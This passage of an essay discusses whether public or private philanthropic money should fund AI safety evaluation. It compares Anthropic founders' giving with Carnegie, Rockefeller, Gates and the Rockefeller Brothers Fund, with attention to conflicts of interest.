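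A public budget has the advantage of drawing on the whole economy, so it does not fall automatically with Anthropic's share price. A stock market crash could still reduce tax revenue and lead a legislature to make cuts.

### Whether private money lets legislatures wait

Ample private funding could make legislators less willing to pay, in line with the free-riding theory. A member of Congress who sees donors offering $1.85 billion a year may reasonably ask why taxpayers should add $20 million. The work would then continue without the legal powers that only Congress can give it.

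So far there is little sign of this. The American centre's budget was already small before the boom in private giving, and Britain has raised its institute's budget during the boom. Some of the donors are also asking for laws, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to replace the state. Dario Amodei published an essay at the end of November on principles for AI legislation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*, though he has an interest in what such laws contain, since they would apply to his company and its competitors.

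Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. This answers part of the democratic objection to philanthropy. It also prevents the fund from paying for a campaign to give a public regulator a proper budget, even if the fund's managers come to think a handoff is the best use of their money.

Governments might also decline to fund some of the work, however rich the donors are. No state replaced MacArthur's grants for criticism of nuclear policy, and a government that uses AI in its own armed forces may not want to fund criticism of that use. Permanent private funding makes the most sense for this kind of work, provided the money does not come mainly from the companies being criticized.

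### Whether Carnegie, Rockefeller or Gates had a similar stake

The earlier donors had business interests too, but none had a comparable stake in the hazards that their foundations worked on.

Andrew Carnegie profited from preparations for war, because his steel company made armour plate for the US Navy. But he sold the company in 1901, and when the Carnegie Corporation began its programme on nuclear war in 1983, he had been dead for more than sixty years and nobody at the foundation owed their fortune to nuclear missiles.

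John D. Rockefeller's money came from oil, which had nothing to do with hookworm. Employers in the American South and Latin America stood to gain from healthier workers, and critics of the health campaigns have emphasised this. The new wheat and rice increased demand for fertiliser and fuel, which benefited the oil industry. In both cases, business gained if the programmes succeeded, whereas an AI company can lose money if an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw.

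Bill Gates made his fortune from software, and his foundation has invested in vaccine companies, including BioNTech in 2019. These investments gave the foundation a financial interest in one remedy for epidemics and might have biased it towards vaccines over clean water or ordinary clinics, but it did not profit from the diseases themselves.

Climate change offers a closer comparison than any of these cases. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose wealth came originally from oil, paid for work on climate change while it still held shares in fossil fuel companies. It announced in 2014 that it would sell them. By then the Rockefeller family had long since stopped running Standard Oil's successors, whereas Anthropic's founders still manage the company, and their grants might pay for tests of its models.
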